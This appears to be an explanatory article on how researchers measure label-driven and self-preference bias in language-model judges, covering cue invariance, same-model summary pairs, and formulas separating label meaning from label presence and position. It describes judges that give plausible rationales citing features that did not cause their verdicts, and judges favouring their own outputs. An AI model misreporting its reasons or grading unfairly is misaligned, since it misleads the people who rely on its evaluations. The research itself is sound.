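# Rationalization bias in language model judges: separating the effect of a label from the quality of the text

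## What a label-driven preference is

A label-driven preference is a choice between two texts that depends on a tag naming their source and not on the texts. Suppose one language model writes two summaries of the same business report, and a second model, the judge, reads the report and both summaries and chooses the better summary. Whoever set up the comparison tagged the first summary "LLM" (large language model) and the second "traditional ML", which falsely implies that older machine-learning software made it by copying sentences from the report. The judge picks the first summary and explains that it covers the report more completely.

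The first summary may be more complete, since two summaries by one model rarely cover exactly the same points. A reader who saw no tags might have picked it too. But the tag could also have determined the choice, with the judge adding the remark about completeness afterwards. One verdict can't separate these possibilities, so experimenters give the judge the same pair under different tags and see how its verdict changes.

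### How a judge returns a verdict

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines *LLM-as-a-judge* as the use of a language model to evaluate another model's outputs, typically against criteria such as correctness, relevance and coherence. Researchers call the evaluating model a judge. It is usually an ordinary language model with an evaluation prompt, though some developers train one for the job. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice.

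*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) is the source of both the comparison of two summaries and the definition of rationalization bias discussed below. Its basic prompt contains the document, the two summaries with a label field beside each, and the question of which summary is better overall. The judge must return a verdict (the first is better, the second is better, or a tie) and a rationale, which is an explanation of two to four sentences in plain English. In the blind condition, which serves as the reference point, the judge sees no labels.

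When two texts are nearly equal, "tie" is often the right answer, and a judge that can't give it has to pick one text, however slight the reason. The prompt in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) accepts only "1" or "2", so any shift in the verdicts is between two forced choices. Tapwal and colleagues allow ties, so they can in principle also observe a judge moving into or out of a tie.

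The order of the verdict and the explanation also matters. Language models generate text from beginning to end, so if the verdict comes first, as it does in both of these prompts, the written explanation can't have produced it. A pairwise prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reverses the order by having the judge compare the two answers in a short explanation before rating each from 1 to 9. That explanation could have contributed to the verdict, though it didn't necessarily.

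Verdicts of this kind feed into public rankings of AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks in which a judge compares the files that two models submitted for the same task. The company fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, so any systematic bias in the verdicts also biases the ratings. To guard against model and position bias, the company randomly renames the submissions A and B, which in effect makes every comparison blind. Its AA-Briefcase test, which makes up 15% of the company's main index, also draws the judge for each pairwise comparison from a panel of three, to reduce bias towards submissions from a judge's own model family.

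Verdicts also become training data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that Claude produces rankings of possible responses that can help train later versions. Model judges are most needed where no program can check an answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies that case by training judges to agree with a gold-standard judge and then using the trained judges to train other models.

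Tied scores are a drawback in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to one query and rewards each relative to the rest of its group. Two responses with the same score provide no basis for favouring one over the other, so the study tracks how often scores tie and treats a lower tie rate as a sign that the judge distinguishes more pairs. By that measure alone, a judge that used a label to separate near-equal answers would look better than one that scored them equally. This is a good reason to measure accuracy and stability too, as the study does.

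### Three claims about one verdict

The statement "The judge chose the first summary because of its label and then covered this up" contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the label changed the verdict. To support it, an experimenter needs to show the judge the same texts in the same order, once with labels and once without, over enough pairs that a few stray reversals don't matter. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of summaries, excluding ties. It picks the first summary in 50 pairs when it sees no labels, and in 80 when the first is labeled "LLM" and the second "traditional ML". Since the texts stayed the same, something about the labels caused a net shift of 30 verdicts.

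The tags may have changed the verdicts through their meaning or merely through their presence. A tag makes the prompt longer and changes its layout, and a judge might respond by favoring whichever summary comes first. Exchanging the labels and leaving everything else alone can separate these explanations. If the count for the first summary drops from 80 to 20, the preference has followed the tag "LLM" to the other text, and the tag's meaning is the obvious explanation. If the count stays at 80, the judge prefers the same summary whichever tag it bears, so the change from the blind condition comes from the presence of the labels rather than their wording. The part of a shift that reverses with the exchange is the label-meaning effect, and the part that appears under both labellings is the label-presence effect, though a real judge may well show both.

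A placebo can also help test whether judges respond to a label's meaning. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that review the work of AI agents, with a short note about the work inserted into the prompt. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. Notes asserting that a particular category was present influenced the judges far more than notes asking them to check for it, and the effect grew with the credibility of the supposed source. These results don't carry over directly to authorship labels, because the source in the notes is someone giving an opinion about the work, not its author.

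A judge may also guess the author from the prose, even without a label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this by removing the prose. Each model picks 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and judges rate the selections with and without labels.

The remaining claim is that the rationale leaves out the label's influence. Establishing this requires evidence that the label affected the verdict, as well as a rationale that doesn't mention it. Marioriyad and colleagues test for both. They swap the labels on fixed answers to see whether the verdicts change, then count how many rationales refer to the label. When the labels were "male" and "female", no rationale mentioned the author's gender, but the verdicts shifted by only about −6 to +4 percentage points, depending on the judge and the dataset, so there was little or no influence to leave out.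 A rationale can also mention a label that had little effect. On factual questions, the judge Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

The most telling pattern would be a judge that praises one text for a quality, then praises the other for the same quality when the labels are swapped. Suppose it rates the first summary as more complete under one labelling and the second as more complete after the swap. The texts are the same, so the two ratings contradict each other, and we can tell that at least one is wrong without a separate measure of completeness.

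For labels, a judge shows rationalization bias in the full sense only when all three claims hold. If the judge follows the label and gives the label as its reason, readers can see the bias and discount the verdict. If adding any pair of tags pushes the judge towards the same summary, regardless of which summary gets which tag, the judge is sensitive to the prompt's format and has no preference for one kind of author, though its remarks about completeness may still be invented. If the label had no effect on the verdict, a poor rationale shows only that the judge explained its choice badly.

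### Faithfulness and cue invariance

Tapwal and colleagues begin their formal account with faithfulness. Let X stand for the evidential features of the fixed texts, meaning whatever in the document and the two summaries bears on their quality. Let r be the judge's ranking and e its explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects exactly the features in X that determine the ranking. They express this as a condition on probabilities:

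Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

If someone already knows everything relevant about the texts, reading the judge's explanation should not change the probability they assign to any verdict. If it does, the explanation contains information about the verdict that the texts don't. Rationalization bias is the "systematic production" of "plausible-but-unfaithful rationales," which are explanations that persuade a human reader but cite features that did not cause the choice.

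The condition fails in the opening example. Suppose the tag "LLM" is on the first summary half of the time and on the second otherwise, and the judge always picks the summary with the tag. The probability that the first summary wins is 1/2 given the texts alone, but 1 given the texts and an explanation that calls the first summary more complete. The two sides of the equation differ because the explanation depends on which summary had the tag.

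However, the formula is less strict than the verbal definition. For example, a judge might always pick the longer summary but always cite accuracy as its reason. Its explanations are false, but the equation still holds, because the texts determine the verdict and so both sides equal 0 or both equal 1. An invented reason satisfies the condition whenever the texts alone determine the verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues have a more practical reason for not testing faithfulness directly. Nobody can observe or control every feature in X. Even two short summaries differ in countless ways, and a direct test would require knowing which of these the judge responded to. They therefore test cue invariance, the property that verdict and rationale stay the same when the labels change and the texts do not. With C for the non-evidential cues, such as labels and badges, it takes two equations:

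Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The first equation requires that the cues not change the probabilities of the verdicts. The second requires that they not change the average, E, of φ, where φ is any measurable property of the rationale, such as how closely its wording resembles a description of one of the labels. Tapwal and colleagues call a violation of the first equation outcome anchoring and a violation of the second rationale anchoring.

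An experimenter who keeps the texts identical to the letter no longer has to measure X, because everything in X stays constant, including features that nobody has thought of. The experimenter also sets C directly, so better texts can't happen to carry better labels, and a systematic difference between conditions is an effect of the cues.

Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliable explanations. The judge that picks by length and writes about accuracy satisfies both equations because it ignores labels, but it misreports its reasons every time. A judge that passes the test with one set of labels could also still be swayed by a different cue.

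The argument for calling it necessary is that if the verdict changes with the label while the texts stay the same, an explanation that cites only the texts has left out a cause. This argument doesn't apply to a judge whose rationale reads "the first summary is better because an LLM wrote it". That judge breaks both equations, since its verdict and its wording depend on C, but it has left nothing out. Marioriyad and colleagues would accept it as faithful, because they require either a stable verdict or a rationale that attributes the change to the cue. A breach of the second equation therefore shows that the label affected the rationale, but whether the rationale mentions the label must be checked separately. Calling the label "non-evidential" also assumes that it carries no information about quality, which is safe for a false tag on one of two equivalent summaries but much less so for a true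 tag on an unfamiliar text.

### Position, length and wording

Labels are one of several things that can sway a judge without making either text better. A position effect is a change of verdict when the two candidates swap places, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has its judge compare every pair twice, once in each order. A length effect is a preference for the longer text whatever its quality, so it requires the texts themselves to differ. *Metric Match* (2026) points to metrics that correct for length by regression. A question-wording effect comes from the instruction to the judge. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges questions such as "is this toxic?" and "is this non-toxic?" about the same material, and even the most consistent judge contradicted itself in 5.69% of cases on average.

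A label effect can appear when only the label changes and the texts, their slots and the question stay the same. The prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tells the judge in three consecutive sentences to disregard order, length and the assistants' names, but an experimenter has to vary them separately to tell their effects apart. If the tag "LLM" is always on the summary in the first slot, a judge that favors that tag and a judge that favors the first slot will return the same verdicts.

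## How two candidates are made equivalent

If a judge sees the same two texts with and without labels and its verdict changes, the content cannot be the cause, even when one text is clearly better. Chance could still change the verdict, because a model that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Tapwal and colleagues remove most of that variation by running their judges at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word.

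When one text is much better than the other, a label may not change which one the judge picks. Tapwal and colleagues compared LLM summaries with summaries by four older programs (LexRank, TextRank, KL-Sum and SumBasic), which extract sentences from the document. Five judges each made 1,000 comparisons per program, giving 20 match-ups. The LLM summaries won all 1,000 comparisons in 18 match-ups, 995 in another and 970 in the closest. If a judge already picks the LLM summary every time, the label "LLM" can't raise its number of wins. A false label could lower that number, but only by outweighing the difference in quality, so a count that stayed at 1,000 wouldn't show that the judge ignores labels.

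Tapwal and colleagues attribute many of these preferences to better coverage and fluency. That's plausible, but we can't confirm it from the counts alone, because five language models might share a bias toward prose written by language models.

### What a shared generator adds

Suppose one model summarizes a document twice, using the same prompt and independent random sampling. The two summaries are exchangeable, which means that swapping the labels "first" and "second" changes no probabilities. A judge may favor long sentences or penalize bullet points, but both summaries are equally likely to have those features. If each summary also appears in each position equally often, the two should win equally often, which is half the time when there are no ties. This gives the experiment a known baseline that doesn't depend on any measure of quality.

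The five judges came close to an even split in the blind comparisons of same-model pairs. They returned no ties and chose the first summary between 460 and 550 times in 1,000. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, the count would have a standard deviation of about 16, so chance would rarely produce the 550 from the judge Mistral-7B, which is about three standard deviations above 500. A slight preference for one position might explain it, although Tapwal and colleagues report that they randomized the order. Labels could still have added at least 450 verdicts for the first summary, compared with at most 30 in the comparisons with the older programs.

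Using one model to write both texts also removes a clue to authorship, because neither label fits one text better than the other. If one summary were written by an LLM and the other extracted from the source, the prose could reveal that the labels had been flipped. A judge given the label "traditional ML" with freshly worded prose might infer that the label is false and ignore it. The flipped labels would then have less effect than the original ones, for a reason unrelated to any bias for or against LLMs.

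Such clues are hard to remove when the candidates come from different models. The candidates in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* are selections from a fixed list and contain no prose. Even so, a simple classifier correctly identified which of ten models had made a selection in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Equal on average

The two texts in a particular pair can still differ in quality. Suppose a company's annual report contains a profit warning, and a model mentions the warning in 70% of its summaries. If two summaries are drawn independently, both mention it 49% of the time, neither does 9% of the time, and exactly one does 42% of the time. In that last case, the summary that mentions the warning is more complete, other things being equal.

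In about 210 of 1,000 pairs, then, only the first summary has the warning, and in about 210 others only the second does. Because these differences cancel in the total, a judge that always rewards the warning, and picks at random when both summaries or neither has it, will choose each summary about 500 times. But there is a good reason for about 420 of those choices.

A net shift in the judge's choices across many pairs is therefore much stronger evidence of a label effect than a single rationale is. A judge that picks the summary labeled "LLM" and praises its completeness may be right about that pair. For quality differences to cancel, the experimenter must also assign labels and slots without regard to content. If the experimenter read both summaries and labeled the better one "LLM", the label would again be tied to quality, the problem that using the same generator solved.

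### Ways of building a pair

The simplest method is to run one prompt twice. In the 2026 study, the model is told to write a concise, faithful summary of 500 words, but the documents are 500 to 1,200 tokens long, or roughly 400 to 900 words. A summary of that length would be more than half as long as even the longest document. The model therefore has few choices about what to leave out, so two summaries of the same document should be more alike than two short summaries of a long report would be.

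A model can also write the same summary in two wordings. The two versions should have the same content, which independently sampled summaries may not, so a judge that calls one version more complete is more likely to be wrong. However, the versions may not be exchangeable. If the model writes the second after the first and tries not to repeat itself, the second may be consistently more awkward. The experimenter can fix this by randomly choosing which version to call the first candidate.

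Tapwal and colleagues describe their same-model pairs in the dataset section as two paraphrases that "preserve semantics but vary superficially," but in the appendix as two summaries sampled independently from one LLM. Blind and labeled verdicts can be compared under either description, because each pair stays the same across the conditions. The difference matters for the rationales, because a claim that one summary covers more is suspect from the start if the two are true paraphrases, but has to be checked if they were sampled independently.

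Two annotators independently compared the pairs for 100 randomly chosen documents to check whether people could tell the summaries apart in quality. For each pair, they picked the better summary or marked a tie. One marked 94 ties and the other 92, so they must have agreed on a tie for at least 86 pairs. It is unclear from these totals whether they found the same few pairs unequal. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, could be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.85 for the choice between "tie" and "not a tie." A tie also meant only that neither summary was clearly better overall, so one could still have lacked a detail.

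Using the same text for both candidates guarantees that they are equal, and the judges in the 2026 study nearly always rated such pairs as ties, whatever the labels. But this is an easy test, because the judge only has to detect that the texts match, and there is no real difference it could cite to justify following a label.

If the texts come from different models, the experimenter needs a measure of quality to match them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* uses the judge's blind scores, from 1 to 7 on each of four dimensions. One of the judge's own selections can be paired with another model's if their average scores differ by at most 0.25 and their scores on each dimension differ by at most 1. Choosing the closest matches gives 40 pairs per judge.

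This method makes the candidates equal in quality according to the judge being tested. That is enough to test whether labels affect that judge's scores, even if other judges would disagree about the quality. Blind scores are noisy, so some candidates will match by chance. The study therefore also tested whether true authorship affected the scores after accounting for the labels, and found no significant effect.

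Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, match texts using outside judges instead. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommend soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar as an easy way to clean it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

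The threshold looks too small for the precision of the scores. The two scoring models differ by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap meant to separate equal from unequal candidates. When three human experts grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues also report that their main conclusions hold for thresholds from 0 to 0.75, which supports those conclusions but doesn't show that any particular pair was classified correctly.

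They also have each judge choose between answers whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points, where the better answer should be obvious. A judge that chose at random would look unbiased on equal pairs, but this check would expose it. Other designs could use the same check.

### The dispute over self-preference

Research on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own outputs, shows what can go wrong when the texts aren't equivalent. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognizing their own summaries also favored them more strongly. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka and Takahashi proposed an explanation that doesn't require self-recognition. They found that models rated low-perplexity texts (those the model finds predictable) higher than human evaluators did, whether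 or not the model had written them. A model's own writing tends to be predictable to it, so the model would rate that writing higher.

Both accounts assume that there is a bias to explain. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they're better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem as a formula. Let δ be the difference in true quality between the judge's response and its rival, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own response. The judge picks its own response with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability and converts 0 into 1/2. A high win rate can come from a large δ or a large b. To isolate the bias, they subtract the win rate that an unbiased judge would give and average over all instructions:

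E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

σ(δ) cannot be observed, so it is estimated from the combined verdicts of three other LLMs. Drawing both candidates from the same model avoids this step. δ is then as likely to take any positive value as the corresponding negative one. Since σ(−δ) = 1 − σ(δ), the average of σ(δ) is exactly 1/2.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own responses to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, which on its own would suggest mild self-preference. But the three outside models preferred Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen undervalued them. The 2.2-point gap may not be meaningful, since the outside models' win rates differed from human ones by 1.5 to 3 points in the three match-ups with human annotations. Some smaller models show a bias far too large for such differences to explain. Llama-3.1-8B gave itself a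 win rate of 49.5% against the 70B version, while the outside models gave it 27.9%.

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can measure quality without another judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On the mathematics problems, when the strongest Qwen and Llama judges preferred their own answer, that answer was correct about 95% to 97% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer over the correct one 86% of the time.

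Even those votes for wrong answers may not be self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to grade anyone's answer to it, and if it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time without any bias towards itself. To test for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, keep the rival answer the same but replace the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They count as self-preference only the resulting drop in the probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer.

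The results vary widely between judges. On a set of factual multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%, which fell by 23.3 points when another model's wrong answers replaced them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability started at 35.5% and fell by only 0.3 points. Overall, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, leaving 10.4% as an excess over the control. About half of their results remain statistically significant after the correction.

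The 89.6% matches, after rounding, the unweighted average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 published results, so a result based on 20 wrong answers counts as much as one based on 2,341. In 16 of those 50 results, the reduction exceeds 100% because the judge was less likely to vote for its own inferior answers than for another model's. Capping these reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

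The percentage also depends on how often the judge guesses. Suppose a judge would vote for its own wrong answer 60% of the time and for any other wrong answer 50% of the time. It has a 10-point bias, but the control would remove 50 of the 60 points, an 83% reduction. A large average reduction can therefore leave a bias big enough to affect a close comparison.

The other four results come from a rerun of the 2024 summarization tests, with GPT-5 judging which summaries were inferior. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models. Each result is based on only 59 to 173 examples and on GPT-5's judgments alone, but none shows any sign of self-preference.

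Differences in quality also explain much of the apparent self-preference in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the study adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the study excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The estimate therefore depends heavily on that exclusion, but a further analysis that kept all ten judges and let the bias vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

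With their score-matched pairs, Yang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had a bias near zero. They measured bias as how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it picked a designated answer when comparing two other models' answers. For LongCat-Flash-Chat these rates were 74.1% and 43.4%, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with a bias of −23 points.

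The subtraction can't fully remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them. Each outside answer can serve as either the designated answer or its rival, so a preference for numbered lists helps some designated answers, hurts others and averages out of the baseline. A judge that prefers numbered lists and also writes them will still appear to favor itself, even if it can't identify its own answer.

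Other recent work finds self-preference that differences in quality don't explain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, by an estimated 0.32 to 2.94 ranks. The size of this gap didn't follow the quality of the models' answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that adjusts for quality and still finds that judges favor models from their own family.

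An experiment on labels doesn't have to settle this dispute if the same model writes both candidates. A judge may favor text from its own model family or text it can easily predict, but on average neither preference will favor one candidate over the other.

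## How labels are varied and the shift is measured

Two summaries from the same model start out equal in quality, so an experimenter can present them to a judge in different ways and count the changes in its verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues use five presentations without changing the summaries.

### The five conditions

A blind condition is hard to set up. Deleting the label fields makes the blind prompt shorter than the others, and filling them with "unknown" gives the text another kind of label. Texts can also name their own source. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that pick products, hotels and academic papers from search results. They had to hide each item's web address and also mask website names in its title and text.

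The original labelling tags candidate 1 as "LLM" and candidate 2 as "traditional ML". Tapwal and colleagues call this condition "True", which is accurate when an older program extracted candidate 2 from the document. In a same-model pair, however, an LLM wrote both candidates, so the label on candidate 2 is false. Flipping the labels makes the one on candidate 2 true and the one on candidate 1 false. If a judge keeps choosing candidate 1 after the flip, we can't conclude that it detected a misleading label, because the flipped labels are no more misleading than the original ones.

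The blind and original prompts differ in both wording and layout. The original and flipped prompts contain the same words, so they differ only in which text has which tag. To keep other differences out of this comparison, Marioriyad and colleagues write every label sentence from one template, with identical punctuation and capitalization, and vary one kind of label at a time.

The placebo condition replaces the authorship labels with badges that look credible but carry no information about quality. If both summaries have equivalent badges, such as arbitrary serial numbers, a shift from the blind condition reflects the presence of a badge. A further shift from the placebo to the original labels reflects the words "LLM" and "traditional ML". If the badges are not equivalent, such as "verified" and "standard", they favor one summary, and the experimenter has to swap them between the summaries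 too.

In the last condition, Reveal-After, the judge gives a verdict under flipped labels, then sees the original labels restored and gives another verdict. The study reports how often the two verdicts differ. That rate is hard to interpret because the judge has both received new labels and answered the same question twice. The correction may itself suggest that the earlier verdict was wrong. A control group of pairs in which the judge answers again with unchanged labels would separate these influences.

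The revision rate also doesn't distinguish judges that move towards the text newly labelled "LLM" from judges that move away from it. Comparing the final verdicts with those under the original labelling would help, since the judge ends up with the same labels in both conditions. For a same-model pair, the "correction" replaces one half-false labelling with another.

### From verdicts to measures

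Tapwal and colleagues start with two measures of how a judge behaves when blind. The equality detection rate (EDR) is the share of equal pairs that the judge calls a tie:

EDR = blind ties on equal pairs / number of equal pairs

A high rate is good only if the judge can also tell unequal texts apart, because a judge that always answered "tie" would score a perfect 1. The rate also depends on how the experimenter decides which pairs are equal. The study counts both identical summaries and near-duplicates as equal.

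Neutrality deviation (ND) measures how far the blind verdicts depart from an even split. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of verdicts for candidates 1 and 2, and let t be the share of ties. The study takes candidate 1's share of the verdicts that aren't ties, p₁/(p₁ + p₂), and computes:

ND = |2p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − 1| × (1 − t)

Since 1 − t equals p₁ + p₂, the formula reduces to |p₁ − p₂|, the gap between the two shares. This gap doesn't show how one-sided a judge is when it picks a winner. A judge that splits its verdicts 55 to 45 has an ND of 0.10, and so does a judge that calls 90% of pairs ties and gives all the rest to candidate 1. Even a judge that flipped a fair coin for each of 1,000 pairs would have an average ND of about 0.025 by chance.

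The remaining measures describe movement away from the blind condition. For each labelling, the study names a favored candidate, meaning the one with the tag "LLM". It then computes the change in the share of verdicts for the favored candidate (Δfav), for the opposite candidate (Δopp) and for ties (Δtie), and keeps only the increases:

LDS = max(0, Δfav)

OLS = max(0, Δopp)

TS = max(0, Δtie)

LDS is the label-directed shift, OLS the opposite shift and TS the tie shift. Their ratio is what the study calls label-anchoring in outcomes:

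LAO = LDS / (LDS + OLS + TS + ε)

The term ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. LAO is meant to be the fraction of all movement that is in the direction the label suggests.

The three changes must add up to zero, because the shares always add up to 1. If a judge never returns a tie, one candidate gains exactly what the other loses, so only one of LDS and OLS can be above zero. LAO is then almost exactly 1 or 0. Suppose the favored candidate wins 500 of 1,000 blind comparisons and 501 of 1,000 labeled ones. LDS is 0.001, and LAO is 1 if we ignore ε, because no other share increased. If the favored candidate won all 1,000 labeled comparisons instead, LDS would be 0.5 and LAO would still be 1.

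For a judge that never ties, LAO records the direction of the shift but not its size. Even a label with no effect could therefore score close to the maximum of 1. If the verdicts vary at random, the favored candidate's count will rise slightly about half the time, and each of those small rises is enough for that score. Tapwal and colleagues also report LDS, which is more informative.

LAO takes intermediate values when a judge's verdicts shift from ties toward both candidates. A judge might go from 80% ties and 10% for each candidate to 40% ties, 40% for the favored candidate and 20% for the other. LDS is then 0.30, OLS is 0.10 and LAO is 0.75.

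These measurements depend on which candidate the label favors. The study's definition makes it candidate 1 under the original labelling and candidate 2 under the flipped one, which fits the idea of following a label. But the caption to its table of flipped same-model pairs still lists candidate 1 as favored. A judge that moves towards candidate 1 after the flip therefore has an opposite shift under the definition but a label-directed shift under the caption. The study also treats candidate 1 as favored in the placebo results, although an uninformative badge shouldn't favor either candidate. As a result, a judge that moved sharply towards candidate 2 under the placebo would have an LAO of 0 and look immune.

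### Separating meaning from presence

Let B, T and F be the shares of verdicts for candidate 1 in the blind, original and flipped conditions. Suppose for now that the judge never ties. The meaning effect changes sign when the tags change places and the presence effect does not, which gives two equations:

T = B + presence + meaning

F = B + presence − meaning

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes B and the presence effect. Adding them removes the meaning effect. Rearranging gives:

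label-meaning effect = (T − F)/2

label-presence effect = (T + F)/2 − B

The flipped condition is needed to distinguish judges that follow the labels from those that don't. For example, two hypothetical judges might both raise their preference for candidate 1 from 50% to 80% when the original labels are added. When the labels are swapped, only the judge that follows them switches to candidate 2.

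| Measure | Label-following judge | Fixed-choice judge |
|---|---|---|
| B (blind) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T (original labelling) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F (flipped labelling) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LDS, original | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LAO, original | 1 | 1 |
| LDS, flipped | 0.30 | 0 |
| OLS, flipped | 0 | 0.30 |
| LAO, flipped | 1 | 0 |
| Label-meaning effect | 0.30 | 0 |
| Label-presence effect | 0 | 0.30 |

Nobody could tell these judges apart from the blind and original conditions, where they have the same LDS and the same LAO.

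Under the flipped labelling, the fixed-choice judge has an LAO of 0, even though 30% of its verdicts have changed from the blind condition. They moved towards candidate 1, exactly as they did under the original labelling, and LAO is 0 only because the "LLM" tag is now on the other text. The score therefore does not show that the judge ignored the misleading labels.

A presence effect is plausible because adding a label field changes the prompt's wording, and judges do react to wording changes that shouldn't matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models a pair of evaluation prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Across ten questions and two judges, the change in wording altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

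The decomposition can always be calculated, but the names "meaning effect" and "presence effect" fit best when the blind split is close to even. Suppose a judge prefers candidate 1 in 70% of blind comparisons and always picks the text labeled "LLM" once it sees labels. T is then 1 and F is 0, so the meaning effect is 0.50 and the presence effect is −0.20. The presence effect is negative because the labels overrode the judge's preference for candidate 1, not because the layout pushed it towards candidate 2. Same-model pairs largely avoid this problem because their expected blind split is even.

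Ties need to be measured separately because labels can change how often a judge picks a winner. For example, a judge might tie on 80% of blind pairs and pick each candidate in 10%. With labels, it ties on 50%, picks the text labeled "LLM" in 40% and picks the other in 10%. Candidate 1's share is 0.10 when blind, 0.40 under the original labeling and 0.10 under the flipped one, so the formulas give a meaning effect of 0.15 and a presence effect of 0.15. The presence effect arises because the judge picks a winner more often when labels are shown. It doesn't indicate a preference for candidate 1, since candidate 2 has a presence effect of the same size. To separate preference from the change in ties, the experimenter can apply the same formulas to the margin p₁ − p₂ and to the share of ties. The margin has a meaning effect of 0.30 and no presence effect, while the share of ties has a presence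 effect of −0.30.

A pairwise verdict also can't show whether the "LLM" label helped one text or the "traditional ML" label hurt the other. Telling these effects apart requires scoring each text separately, both with its label and blind, as in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.

### Crossing labels with slots

When labels push a judge towards candidate 1 whichever way round they are, the obvious possible cause is position. If candidate 1 was always in the first slot in the invented example, the fixed-choice judge may pick the first text more often when the prompt contains labels, regardless of which candidate it is.

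To separate the effect of position from that of the label, the experimenter shows each pair in both orders under both labellings, which makes four labelled prompts. If the fixed-choice judge is following position, its share for candidate 1 will be 0.80 when candidate 1 comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, under either labelling. The label-following judge's share for candidate 1 will be 0.80 when candidate 1 has the tag "LLM" and 0.20 when it doesn't, in either order. The label-meaning effect is the average of (T − F)/2 over the two orders. The slot effect is half the difference between candidate 1's share when it comes first and when it comes second, averaged over the two labellings.

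The design also includes two blind prompts, one in each order. They show whether the judge favors the first slot even without labels or only when labels are present. The full design needs six judgments per pair, compared with three for a design that uses one order.

Song and colleagues use the four labeled prompts in one of their experiments. They take two items that meet the same requirements, one from a website that the agent tends to prefer and one from a website that it tends to avoid. They keep the titles and contents fixed, swap the displayed sources, and present each version in both orders. They then measure the share of choices that go to the item displaying the preferred source, minus the share that go to the other item. If every trial ends in a choice, this difference equals T − F, or twice the label-meaning effect. For Llama-4-Maverick on shopping tasks, it was 64.7 percentage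 points, which corresponds to a label-meaning effect of about 32 points. The items in a pair needn't be equally good, because each one displays each source equally often and any advantage in content cancels.

Testing every possible order is impractical for longer lists, since ten search results can appear in more than 3.6 million orders. In their main experiment, Song and colleagues instead rotate each list, so a list of ten needs only ten runs and every item appears once in every position.

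Tapwal and colleagues randomize the order of the two texts in each trial. This balances position on average but doesn't measure its effect. If a pair appears in one order without labels and in the other with them, a change in the verdict could be due to the labels or the order.

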